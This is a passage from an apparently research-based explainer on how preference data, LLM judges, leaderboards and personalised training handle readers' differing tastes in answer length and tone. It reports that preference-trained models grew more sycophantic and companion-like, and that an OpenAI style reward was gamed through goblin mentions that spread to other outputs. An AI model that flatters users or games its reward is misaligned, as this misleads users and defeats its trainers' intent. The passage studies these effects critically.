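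The judges also favoured particular responses to prompts that divide people. When one answer complied with a borderline request and the other refused, the judge preferred compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. For ambiguous prompts, answers that covered several readings scored an average of 8.48 out of 10, while answers that asked the user what they meant scored 6.94. On WildBench, a model that asked for clarification lost in five of the six cases that Zhang and colleagues found. The sample is tiny, but penalising clarifying questions would be bad for readers with different tastes, because asking is one of the few ways to find out what a stranger wants.

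One proposed remedy is to remove divisive prompts from benchmarks. This would stop a judge from penalizing defensible choices, but it would also remove the prompts that show how readers differ. It seems better to keep these prompts and report their results separately.

Arena now supplements human votes with a model-based feature called AutoEval, which its *Product Changelog* says launched on 30 July 2026. A reward model trained on millions of past votes scores a new model's answers, giving a provisional rank in under an hour. In a test on models released after April 2026, this ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. AutoEval also records each comparison as a probability instead of a win or a loss, which avoids exaggerating small preferences.

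The announcement acknowledges that "different users value different qualities". But AutoEval produces one score per answer, so a correlation of 0.98 shows only that it predicts the average voter well. It could reach that figure without helping to predict what a particular reader wants.

### Replacing the ranking with a lottery

Some researchers want leaderboards to stop ranking models in a single order, because one order can't represent conflicting preferences. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on maximal lotteries, the voting rule that Maura-Rivero and colleagues proposed for training. The rule gives each model a probability instead of a rank. The models with a positive probability form an unordered top tier, and a company can't distort the result by entering copies of its model.

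Khalaf and colleagues found that maximal lotteries have a weakness of their own. When they applied the rule to public Arena votes, all the probability went to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was strongest on average but less popular with people who wrote in certain languages. Small changes in the mix of voters can also move the lottery sharply. So they propose a variant, the robust lottery, which maximizes the win rate under the least favourable mix of groups:

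choose p to maximize the minimum, over group mixes w and rivals q, of the win rate of p against q

The analyst decides how far w may depart from the mix in the data. Allowing no departure gives the ordinary maximal lottery, while allowing any mix means the lottery has to protect every group. When the groups were prompt languages, the robust lottery spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On held-out votes, Khalaf and colleagues found that robust lotteries improved the win rate in the worst-served groups and slightly reduced it in the best-served ones. They found the same pattern with ethnic groups in HUMAINE.

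The language groups sometimes disagreed about which of two models was better. For the five most divisive pairs, two groups drawn at random in proportion to their size had opposite majorities between 42% and 47% of the time. For instance, Claude Opus 4 Thinking was stronger overall, but Gemini 2.0 Flash was much more popular in languages other than English. Chance probably contributed to these disagreements, because these pairs were the most extreme of many and smaller language groups cast few votes on any one pair. The improvement on held-back votes is better evidence that the differences are real.

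Choosing a model by lottery seems unnecessary when the groups are languages, because a service can see what language a prompt is in and use the best model for that language. A lottery makes more sense when a service can't tell which group a reader belongs to, as with tastes in length. But computing a robust lottery requires votes sorted by group, and the public Arena data identify voters only by the language of their prompts.

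Robust lotteries also don't account for how strongly people feel, since they use the same votes as every other rule. In the earlier example with short, medium and long answers, a robust lottery that protects both groups would pick short and long half the time each. It would never pick medium, because neither group ranks it first. The mean utility would be 0.65, well below the 0.86 for always giving the medium answer.

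### What an overall ranking is good for

Overall rankings are still useful. Suppose a company has to choose one model for a help desk and knows nothing about the people who will write in. A sensible choice is the model that a randomly chosen user is most likely to prefer over a randomly chosen rival, and a ranking by average win rate (the Borda count) identifies that model. Individual rankings wouldn't help because the company doesn't know which individual is asking.

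Overall rankings also get the large differences right. A model that leads another by 200 points wins about three battles in four, and few groups of readers would reverse such a gap. In HUMAINE, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and first among older people in both countries, so a company that ignored age and followed the overall ranking would have made a good choice for most users. Disagreement matters most when models are ranked close together. Choosing the wrong one then makes little difference to the average user, but it may matter a lot to some users, because an average lead of 10 points can result when one group strongly prefers one model and a slightly smaller group strongly prefers the other.

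The unadjusted ranking may be more useful to the help desk than the style-controlled one, because customers will receive the model's answers at their actual length, while style control predicts how models would compare if their answers were equally long. The style-controlled ranking is better for a developer who plans to set the length with instructions, because it gives more weight to the qualities that remain after the length changes. On SEAL Showdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro is first in one ranking and fourth in the other.

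The company also needs its customers to resemble the voters. HUMAINE publishes results by group and weights them to a known population, an approach that would let a service for pensioners use a ranking based on older people's votes. Arena already publishes separate rankings for coding, expert-level prompts and several occupations, which helps when the company knows the task. To produce a ranking for readers who like short answers, a leaderboard would have to record its voters' preferences for length.

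## What would feedback need to record to preserve disagreement?

To preserve disagreement, a dataset needs all individual judgments, a code linking those made by the same person, and answers that differ in the qualities people disagree about. Most preference datasets lack at least one of these. Developers collect some of the missing information and then delete it, so keeping it would take almost no extra work.

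### What developers throw away

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia and its contractor, Scale AI, filtered out disagreement among raters. If the first three raters' helpfulness scores for an answer, on a scale of 0 to 4, were more than 2 points apart, two more people scored it. The companies then kept only the three raters who agreed most, removed people who consistently disagreed with others, and dropped any pair whose remaining scores were still more than 2 points apart. The last step removed about 10% of the samples, and the cleaning as a whole excluded about half of all annotations.

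Suppose five people score the long answer about the necklace. Three give it a 4, and two who wanted something short give it a 1. Keeping only the three scores that agree most leaves the 4s, so the average rises from 2.8 to 4 and the answer looks like a unanimous success. A rater who always wants short answers may disagree with the others so often that the contractor removes all their scores.

The cleaning was meant to remove careless scores, which was a sensible aim. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, and a reward model trained on the cleaned scores led RewardBench, a standard test, in June 2024. Clearer instructions explain some of the rise, but deleting scores that disagree automatically raises agreement. RewardBench has a single correct choice for each prompt, so it can't measure how well a reward model serves readers with different preferences. Wang, Dong and colleagues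 acknowledge that some of the disagreement may have come from individual preferences.

In the published data, the correlation between an answer's verbosity and its helpfulness is only 0.06. Wang, Dong and colleagues infer that length had little influence on the raters. But the correlation would also be near zero if some raters liked long answers and others disliked them, or if most preferred a medium length. Opposing tastes are a plausible explanation, since Zhang and colleagues, who restored the deleted scores, listed verbosity as a cause in 44% of the diverging pairs they examined.

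The table lists four common losses and what each one prevents anybody from learning.

| Missing from the dataset | What nobody can then learn about length or tone |
|---|---|
| Which rater made each choice | Whether the same people choose the brief or blunt answer every time |
| Individual labels, after a majority vote | Whether the vote for the warmer answer was close or unanimous |
| Strength of preference | Whether the outvoted readers find the long answer useless or just a little tedious |
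| Pairs with high disagreement | Which kinds of request divide readers over length or tone |

### Why anonymous pairs aren't enough

Even a dataset that keeps every vote can hide opposite tastes. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) reports that, under certain conditions, comparisons of two answers can't identify hidden types of rater, and rankings of three or more are necessary. The part about three or more answers comes from a 2012 economics paper by Fox and colleagues. Raheja and Pochhi repeat the result in their survey, but they credit the wrong authors and leave out the conditions.

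The problem arises when each rater makes a single anonymous choice. Suppose a reader's score for an answer is w × length, where length is −1 for short, 0 for medium and 1 for long. Half the readers have a weight w of 2 and half have a weight of −2. When they compare the long answer with the medium one, the share who choose the long one is

½ × σ(2) + ½ × σ(−2) = ½

because σ(−2) equals 1 − σ(2). Every other pair splits evenly too. If all the readers were indifferent to length, they would produce exactly the same votes, so more voters wouldn't help.

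Uneven splits have the same problem. If 60% of readers put a weight of 2 on length and 40% put a weight of −2 on it, the votes look the same as if 20% had a weight of 2 and 80% didn't care about length.

Each reader now picks a favourite from all three answers. The Bradley–Terry formula extends to this case, with the chance of picking an answer equal to its e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all three.

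| Readers | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half have a weight of 2, half −2 | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Half have a weight of 1, half −1 | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| All indifferent | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Readers with opposite tastes avoid the medium answer, so their choices no longer cancel out. The share of readers who choose the medium answer also shows how strong the tastes are. Each reader only has to pick a favourite from the three answers once.

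The theorem has several conditions besides an unlimited supply of readers:

- Each reader's score is a weighted sum of known features, and choices follow the formula above.
- Extreme weights are rare enough, which is true of bell curves and most other common distributions.
- The features of the answers vary freely over a continuous range that includes zero.
- Readers' weights are unrelated to the prompts and answers they see.

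Real data can easily violate the last two assumptions. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that developers assign prompts at random, but PRISM's participants wrote their own, and people who like detail may ask different questions. A score of w × length also can't represent a reader who likes the medium-length answer best. Adding length squared as a second feature would solve that, but an answer's length determines its square, so the two features can't vary independently and the proof no longer applies as written.

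Chidambaram and colleagues show that a person's weights can also be recovered if that person compares enough varied pairs of answers, so three answers aren't strictly necessary either, despite the survey's wording. If someone picks the long answer over the medium one 88% of the time, their weight must be about 2, since σ(2) is 0.88. The number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features, which is manageable for length alone but not for everything that makes up a writing style.

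Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous votes on a pair of answers reveal only the average preference. Repeat votes by the same rater show how much of the disagreement lasts, and an option to abstain shows how often raters have no real preference. They tested the theory only on synthetic data.

In simulations, offering raters three options instead of two made their choices slightly easier to predict. Chidambaram and colleagues invented three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had each simulated user choose once from either two or three phrases describing personality traits. They then sorted the users into likely types and trained a model for each type. For the two opposite personalities, the best models predicted choices with 52% and 55% accuracy after training on choices between two phrases, and 58% for both after training on choices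 among three. When the researchers supplied the true types and plenty of data, accuracy was 76% and 77%. Knowing something about the raters therefore helps a lot. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that even minimal information about them improves training.

### Why the answers have to differ

Raters can't show that they prefer two-sentence answers if every answer they see is 350 words long. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that language models rarely offer enough variety by default. In their example, a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith, while others want a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, the votes can't record a preference for a religious one.

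To measure the problem, they surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests. Three were hand-picked to represent two opposing values and a balance between them, and the fourth was a model's default answer. The values came from two scales widely used in international surveys, one running from tradition to secular reasoning and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular reasoning and self-expression, a range that covered the preferences of only 41% of participants.

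Developers usually get candidate answers by sampling a model several times independently. Only 15% of sets of four such answers included at least one that favoured tradition, and only 30% included at least one that favoured security. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, didn't reliably help, because different words can express the same values.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead had one model write all four answers in a single reply and told it to "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. This method raised the figures to 60% for tradition and 53% for security, although neither value was mentioned in the instruction.

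They then tested whether the extra variety helps training. Using PRISM's prompts, they compared three sets of candidates: independent samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from the same Llama model. An LLM judge simulated a rater who always prefers one value, and they trained models on its choices. With independently sampled candidates, even those from 21 models, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value better than the original model about half the time, no better than chance. With negatively correlated samples, the fine-tuned models did so in about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

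This is strong evidence that the choice of candidates matters, since everything else stayed the same. But the same judge picked the training answers and scored the results, and it had one consistent taste. The experiment doesn't show that developers could recover a mixture of tastes from real raters, and it didn't test length or tone. Developers could ask for four answers of different lengths, but the effects of length would still be mixed up with those of content, and they would learn little from the votes about any feature they hadn't thought to vary.

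Zhang, Milli and colleagues used their sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset from the same five countries. For the opening message, raters choose among three negatively correlated answers and one default answer. The table compares this dataset with PRISM and Anthropic's dialogue data, which many studies of length bias have used.

| | Anthropic's dialogue data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
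|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Judgments separated by rater | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each, which let researchers see how opinion splits on a particular request. Zhang, Milli and colleagues call it the first preference dataset in which several raters judge the same prompt, but MultiPref already had four raters per pair. Community Alignment's larger advantage is its median of 67 comparisons per person, more than three times PRISM's, which should make individual tastes easier to estimate.

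### Rating length separately from quality

Raters can also describe an answer's length without saying whether they like it. In the original *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a pool of about 200 raters scored answers from 0 to 4 separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Two people who disagree about whether the 356-word necklace answer is good can still agree that it should score 4 for verbosity.

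Raters won't always agree on verbosity, because the HelpSteer2 guidelines tell them to judge length against what the prompt calls for. In one of the guidelines' examples, answering "No" to a yes-or-no question gets a 0 for verbosity, while an eight-word sentence with the same meaning gets a 2. Agreement on verbosity in the final data was 0.55, compared with 0.79 for helpfulness. Some of that gap arose because Nvidia filtered the data by disagreement about helpfulness, and because verbosity scores varied less, which tends to lower this measure of agreement. But people who expect different amounts of detail will also disagree about what counts as average.

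Developers can use these scores to train a model that writes at a requested level. The method, called SteerLM, works as follows:

1. Train a model to predict the scores that raters would give an answer.
2. Use it to score a large collection of existing answers.
3. Train a language model on those answers, with the scores placed in front of each one, so that it learns what an answer with a verbosity of 1 or 4 looks like.

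A user or developer can then request high helpfulness and low verbosity. In the HelpSteer experiments, raising the requested verbosity lengthened the average answer from 422 to 1,125 characters, or from roughly 70 words to 190. Raising the requested complexity had a much smaller measured effect, increasing the reading level from 8.5 to 9.1 in American school grades. That measure is based only on word and sentence length, so it can miss harder ideas. At low complexity, the model explained gravity as a force that pulls everything together, while its high-complexity answer included the curvature of spacetime.

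Step 3 doesn't guarantee that an answer will match the request. SteerLM 2.0, introduced with HelpSteer2, therefore trains the model towards the probabilities given by Bayes' rule:

P(answer | prompt, scores) ∝ P(scores | prompt, answer) × P(answer | prompt)

Suppose a model normally writes the short and long necklace answers equally often. The predictor gives the short one a 60% chance of scoring 1 for verbosity and the long one a 5% chance. When asked for verbosity 1, the ideal model writes the short answer 92% of the time (0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05)). Wang, Dong and colleagues trained and tested this version at only one group of settings, so their results don't show how well it follows other requests.

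Researchers still build on this work. *Steerable by Design* (2026) compares its method with SteerLM-style training, and *ORBIT* (2026) uses HelpSteer's scores to steer a model towards concise answers without further training.

HelpSteer has no scale for warmth, formality or flattery, but Wang, Dong and colleagues also trained their predictor on humour ratings from the volunteer-made Open Assistant dataset, so the method isn't limited to length. A warmth scale would need raters who broadly agree on what sounds warm.

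Separate scores also don't show which reader wants which level, so someone still has to choose a default. Nvidia's default for verbosity went from 4 in HelpSteer to 2 in HelpSteer2, whose answers were about three times as long. Combining verbosity scores with each rater's choices would let developers estimate how much detail that person prefers, relative to what the question calls for.

### What fuller records would cost

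Once people have made their judgments, keeping rater codes, individual labels and disputed pairs adds little cost, but collecting more judgments per prompt is expensive. On a fixed budget, using ten raters per prompt instead of one means covering a tenth as many prompts, and a reward model needs varied prompts to handle requests no rater has seen. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that even well-funded projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of judgments, a tiny fraction of what billions of users would require. That figure is too low for the largest developers, since Wang, Dong and colleagues note that Meta used over a million comparisons for Llama 2, but even a million is very few for billions of users.

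If 60% of readers prefer the longer of two answers, three raters will all agree 28% of the time, which hides the split, while ten will all agree less than 1% of the time. Ten votes still have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, enough to distinguish a 9–1 majority from an even split but not a 6–4 one. Developers probably don't need ten raters for every prompt, though. A reasonable compromise is to use many raters on a sample of prompts, to learn which kinds of request divide people, and one rater with a known code on each of the rest. Community Alignment does something similar by mixing shared prompts with ones that raters write themselves.

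Showing raters more answers also makes each judgment harder. HelpSteer had four answers per prompt, but Nvidia cut this to two in HelpSteer2 to reduce raters' mental effort. That is too few for the theorem, which requires at least three. If all three were as long as the long necklace answer, raters would have to read over 1,000 words before choosing, and their fatigue would add noise.

Linking judgments to individuals also creates a privacy risk. A taste for short answers is hardly sensitive, but repeated choices between religious and secular answers could reveal someone's faith. A random code for each rater is enough to record disagreement about length, without their age, ethnicity or politics. The code protects raters less if they also write their own prompts or explain their choices, because their words may identify them.

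Finally, some raters can't say what they want. In PRISM, people's general priorities barely predicted the length they preferred, and many participants in Wu's experiment defended answers they had rejected. Raters explained their choices in 44% of Community Alignment's comparisons, and developers should check those explanations against what the same people choose elsewhere. Scoring verbosity is easier for raters, because they only have to notice that an answer is wordy, not describe the ideal length. An option to abstain would also help raters who have no preference.

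## Can each reader be given their own length and tone?

This is possible to some extent. Readers can ask for shorter or warmer answers, and products can store such requests as settings. Training a model on each reader's past choices has so far added little. In an experiment with 530 people, it did only slightly better than training on everyone's choices together.

### Settings in ChatGPT

Users can set ChatGPT's style by writing custom instructions, choosing a base style, or adjusting separate controls for features such as warmth. The table lists the main changes OpenAI made to these settings between November 2025 and October 2026.

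| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 November 2025 | New settings apply to all chats, including existing ones |
| 12 November 2025 | Eight base styles: Default, Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid, Quirky, Cynical and Nerdy |
| 19 December 2025 | Separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis |
| 17 March 2026 | Nerdy removed, and its users moved to Default |
| 15 July 2026 | Limit on custom instructions raised from 1,500 to 5,000 characters on paid plans |

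Custom instructions are the most flexible option because the user can write anything, such as a request for two-sentence answers. OpenAI's *Customizing ChatGPT* (2025) suggests using them for tone, level of detail and areas of focus.

Efficient is the only base style that is mainly about brevity, but it also changes the tone, so it might not suit a reader who wants short, kind answers. In OpenAI's sample answers to a request for quick advice before a presentation, the Default answer has 52 words and the Efficient one has 24. When a user worries about an unanswered message that someone has read, the Efficient reply ends, "Without more data you cannot conclude anything."

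The separate controls each have three positions, "more", "default" and "less", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*. None of them sets length. In November 2025 OpenAI said it was experimenting with a control for concision, but it didn't include one in the controls it released in December, and the release notes up to 30 October 2026 don't mention one.

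The tone controls are meant to leave length unchanged. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes the lower warmth setting as making an answer more neutral while keeping its length and completeness. Its two sample answers about preparing for a job interview are each 26 words long, but the neutral one recommends researching the company and confirming logistics, while the warm one omits both and suggests showing curiosity about the team. As with Lambert's two replies about a presentation, the advice changed along with the tone.

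A user can combine these settings, for example by choosing Efficient and then adding warmth. But a base style isn't supposed to affect an email or code that the user asks for, and a saved memory or an instruction in the conversation can override it. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced "fast answers" to common factual questions, which ignore the user's past chats and memories. Users can turn this feature off.

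Developers who build on OpenAI's models can control length more directly. In August 2025, the company introduced a verbosity setting with GPT-5 that they can set to low, medium or high.

There is little evidence on how many people use such settings. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the Nerdy style produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses, but this figure counts responses rather than users and covers only one style. There is even less evidence on how well models follow the settings. OpenAI said that GPT-5.1 followed custom instructions and style preferences more reliably than before, but gave no figures. The HelpSteer experiments did show that a model can learn to vary the length of its responses on request.

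### When one reader's style reaches everyone

The Nerdy style also shows how training for one group of users can affect the rest. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit partly to a reward it had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned a goblin or gremlin.

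Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the others. OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy style, but during training creature words also became more common in answers written without the Nerdy instructions, and by nearly the same proportion. According to OpenAI, the habit spread through the shared model, and some goblin-filled answers then became training data for later models.

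GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy style, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. Mentioning goblins is harmless, but flattery or long answers could spread in the same way. A developer who rewards flattery for the users who want it would need to check that the model hasn't started flattering everyone.

### Learning a vector for each reader

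To use settings, readers must know what they want and find the right menu. Personalized training is instead meant to infer their preferences from the answers they choose. One method, P-DPO (personalized direct preference optimization), trains a single language model for everyone but gives it a different learned input for each user.

A language model converts each token of a prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. P-DPO places extra vectors in front of the prompt, as if the user had typed a few more words, though these vectors don't correspond to real words. In the version tested on people, they take up the space of ten tokens. Training adjusts them along with the model so that the model better predicts that user's choices.

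Learning all those numbers separately for each person would take far too much data. P-DPO therefore learns a small set of shared components and gives each user a weight on each one:

user's vector = w₁ × component 1 + w₂ × component 2 + …

If one component made answers shorter and another made them warmer, a reader who likes short, cool answers would get a high weight on the first and a low weight on the second. The components won't necessarily separate length from tone this neatly, but because readers share them, what the model learns from one reader can help it serve another.

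The training objective extends ordinary DPO by making an answer's score depend on whose vector comes before the prompt:

s_u(A) = β × log(new probability of A with user u's vector / old probability of A)

For each preference pair, training then reduces this penalty:

−α × log σ(s_u(chosen) − s_u(rejected)) − (1 − α) × log σ(s_0(chosen) − s_0(rejected))

The first part uses the vector of the person who made the choice. The second uses a generic vector, labelled 0, that is the same for everyone. The developer sets α between 0 and 1 to decide how much each part counts.

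Suppose a reader chooses the short necklace answer when most people choose the long one. With her own vector, the model scores the short answer 1 point higher, which gives a penalty of 0.31. With the generic vector, it scores the short answer 1 point lower, which gives a penalty of 1.31. If α is 0.5, the weighted total is 0.81. Training can reduce the first part by adjusting her weights, which mostly affects her. In the second part, her choice is one of thousands, and the choices of the majority who like long answers will outweigh it.

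A new user has no weights yet, so the model uses the generic vector, which reflects the preferences that training users had in common. The new user therefore gets responses close to those that pooled training would produce. Tailoring responses to that user requires collecting some of their choices and training on them.

### Testing personalized training on people

Researchers usually test such methods on language models that play the part of users. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested P-DPO on the people whose preferences it had learned. In September 2025, about two years after the PRISM study, they brought back 530 of its participants, from 52 countries, to compare four models without knowing which was which:

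- the base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model with Meta's ordinary preference training
- the same model after pooled training, which was ordinary DPO on all the PRISM choices
- the same model after personalized training with P-DPO on the same data
- an untrained Llama model, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, whose prompt described the participant

In the last case, the description contained either demographic facts alone or those facts plus a profile that GPT-4o wrote from the person's survey and past conversations.

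Every participant completed four rounds, one each on any subject, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they typed an opening message, saw an answer from each of the four models and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription.

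| | Personalized training | Pooled training | Base model | Personalized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite after one answer | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Rating after the conversation, compared with the base model | +5.8 | +4.3 | – | −3.6 |
| Weekly price, compared with the base model | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | – | −$0.22 |
| Mean length of the first answer, in characters | 355 | 355 | 306 | 262 |

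Both trained models clearly beat the base model, and pooled training produced about three quarters of the gain in ratings and in the price people would pay.

The gap between personalized and pooled training was so small that chance might explain it. In the first choices, the gap was about 65 rounds out of 1,984, equivalent to the personalized model winning 53% of direct comparisons with the pooled one. The p-value was 0.054 after correction for multiple tests, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. After the full conversations, the two models' chances of being ranked first did not differ detectably, but the difference in ratings, 1.5 points out of 100, was statistically significant.

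Kirk and colleagues had expected contradictory preferences to make pooled training worse for each individual, and were surprised that it did so well. One explanation is that people largely want the same things. Another is that a pooled model can already adapt to the prompt. If people who ask about religion tend to like gentle answers and people who ask about tax tend to like blunt ones, the model can learn to give both without any information about who is asking. Participants who returned to their old subjects would then get answers fairly well suited to them from the pooled model too.

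The personalized prompt did worse than no personalization. This is weak evidence against custom instructions, because the prompts described the person instead of making a request such as "keep it short", and the models were small. Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with leading models.

### How much of the gain was length

Models that wrote longer answers were chosen more often. For first answers, each additional 100 characters (about 17 words) multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57.

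This allows a rough estimate of the effect of length alone. The trained models' first answers were 49 characters longer than the base model's, which corresponds to odds 1.25 times as high (1.57^0.49). The actual figures were 1.46 for personalized training and 1.31 for pooled training, so length could account for more than half of the personalized model's lead and about four fifths of the pooled model's. The personalized prompt made answers 44 characters shorter, which corresponds to odds 0.82 times as high. The actual figure was 0.80, so the prompt's poor result may have had almost nothing to do with personalization.

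When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personalized model kept a significant lead over the base model on all three measures, while the pooled model's lead shrank more. They take this as a sign that the personal vectors captured something beyond verbosity. That may be right, but the two trained models wrote answers of about the same average length, so adjusting for length should reduce both leads by a similar amount and leave the small gap between the two models about the same.

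An average of 355 characters also can't show whether the personalized model wrote less for readers who like short answers and more for the rest, because a model trained on pooled feedback can reach the same average by writing about that much for everyone. Comparing the personalized model's answer lengths between these groups would be the most direct test of whether it had learned each reader's preferred length.

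All of these answers were short, averaging no more than about 60 words, as in PRISM. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether personalized training could distinguish readers who want the 53-word necklace answer from those who want the 356-word version.

### Flattery

Training on preferences also made the models more flattering. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. The preference-trained models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two models on sycophancy, which covers flattery, excessive agreement and avoiding disagreement. They also scored 0.63 points higher on relationship-seeking, which covers presenting themselves as companions or claiming to share the user's experiences, and 0.46 points higher on specificity, or how concrete and tailored their answers were.

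With length and the other traits held fixed, participants' ratings were 4.9 points higher for each additional point of specificity, 2.3 higher for sycophancy and 1.1 higher for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by the trained models' increase in each trait gives about 2.2 rating points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking, compared with the trained models' average lead of about 6.9 points over the other two. Sycophancy was therefore a modest part of their appeal, and specificity seems to have contributed more, though these are correlations and the traits may be linked to others that nobody measured.

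These increases are averages over both trained models, so they show that preference training increases flattery, but not whether personalized training increases it more than pooled training does. Personalized training is still a concern because a personal vector doesn't include the choices of other people who dislike flattery. In pooled data, those choices would offset the choices of a reader who keeps picking the answer that agrees with them. But personalized training could also let a reader who dislikes compliments get rid of them, which a pooled model can't guarantee.

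The conversations also showed a feedback loop. When a participant was more flattering or agreeable than usual, the model's next message tended to be too, and the model had a similar but weaker effect on the participant. Both effects were small, but the conversations lasted only minutes, and a personalized assistant might learn from the same reader for years. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that people can like flattery in a short test and complain about it later. A system that keeps learning would need to give later complaints more weight than early approval.

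### Simulated readers

Testing on people is slow and expensive, so Kirk and colleagues checked whether simulated users would have given the same results. They had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics and their own descriptions of their values and what they wanted from an AI. In one version, the simulated user read the real person's four conversations and then ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking them.

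| | Picked the person's favourite of the four models |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Simulated user with its own conversations | 32.3% |
| Simulated user reading the person's conversations | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% |

The last row shows how often a participant's highest-rated model was also the one they ranked first in the same round. This is a realistic ceiling, since people aren't perfectly consistent.

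The simulated users did reproduce the average results, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 between their overall scores for the models and the human ones. Such high correlations are fairly easy to get with only four models, two of them clearly better than the others. The simulated users who read the real conversations could tell that training helped but not whether personalization did, since they ranked pooled training above personalized training, the reverse of the human order.

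Simulated users also had strong biases. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the model listed first as the best 44.9% of the time and the one listed last 7.2% of the time. Real users ranked each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. Simulated users were also much more flattering, averaging 3.4 out of 10 for flattery against 1.2 for real users. When a simulated user became more flattering, the model became less flattering in its next message, whereas with real users it became more so. A developer who relied on these simulations could miss that feedback loop.

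GPT-4o was an old model by the time of the study, and Kirk and colleagues point to newer simulators with richer profiles and special training. Simulated users are more accurate about people on average than about any one person, so their errors matter most for personalization.

### Why six conversations aren't enough

The small gain in PRISM-X is consistent with what Chen and colleagues found when they tried to predict choices in the original PRISM data. They first built a pooled model that used features of the answers, such as length, and the language model that wrote each one to predict which of two answers a person would score higher. It was right for 65.8% of pairs in conversations it hadn't seen. They then added different kinds of information about the person.

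| Added to the pooled model | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The person's written requests and comments in other conversations | +0.13 |
| The person's ratings of each language model in other conversations | +0.13 |
| The person's description of what they want from an AI | +0.06 |
| Feature weights learned from the person's other conversations | −0.02 |
| The person's stated priorities, combined with features of the answers | −0.23 |
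| Demographics and experience with language models | −0.55 |
| No personal information, but a more flexible pooled model | +1.11 |

Adding the best personal information corrected 13 predictions in 10,000, while using a better pooled model corrected 111. Written requests and comments were the only personal source with a 95% interval entirely above zero, and one such result among a dozen comparisons could be luck. These results don't independently confirm PRISM-X, because both studies used the same people's choices from 2023.

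Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much people value length, but personal information helps little, mostly because each person supplied only about six conversations. Even in their simulation with real differences built in, length weights estimated from the two halves of a person's conversations had a correlation of only 0.044.

The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard formula for combining repeated measurements, converts this into a reliability of about 0.08 for all six conversations together. The best guess about a person's weight should therefore move only 8% of the way from the average towards the estimate from their own data. If a reader's six conversations give a weight of −0.5, a strong dislike of long answers, and the average is 0.23, the best guess is about 0.17. The system should still predict that this reader likes longer answers.

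By the same formula, reaching a reliability of 0.5 would take about 65 conversations. A more efficient method might need fewer, and the estimate assumes that tastes stay the same. A regular chatbot user could hold 65 conversations in a month or two, but would have to judge several answers in each. When a person had five or more earlier conversations, using their ratings of each language model improved accuracy by 0.32 points, but the interval was −0.17 to 0.79, so it's unclear whether more history was already helping.

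Even perfect knowledge of someone's length weight would change few predictions, because most people in PRISM lean towards longer answers. If two answers differ only in that one is a standard deviation longer, a reader with a weight of 0.06 and a reader with a weight of 0.40 should both prefer the longer one, as the average reader does. Their weights lead to different predictions only if something else favours the shorter answer by between 0.06 and 0.40. The two answers are then fairly close in overall appeal, which is also when a reader's choice is least consistent.

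A small average gain can also hide a large benefit to a few people. If 2% of readers had unusual tastes, and personal information improved predictions by 6.5 points for them but not at all for anyone else, the average gain would be 0.13 points. These results don't show that this happened, but average accuracy is a poor way to detect it.

### A benchmark for personal preferences

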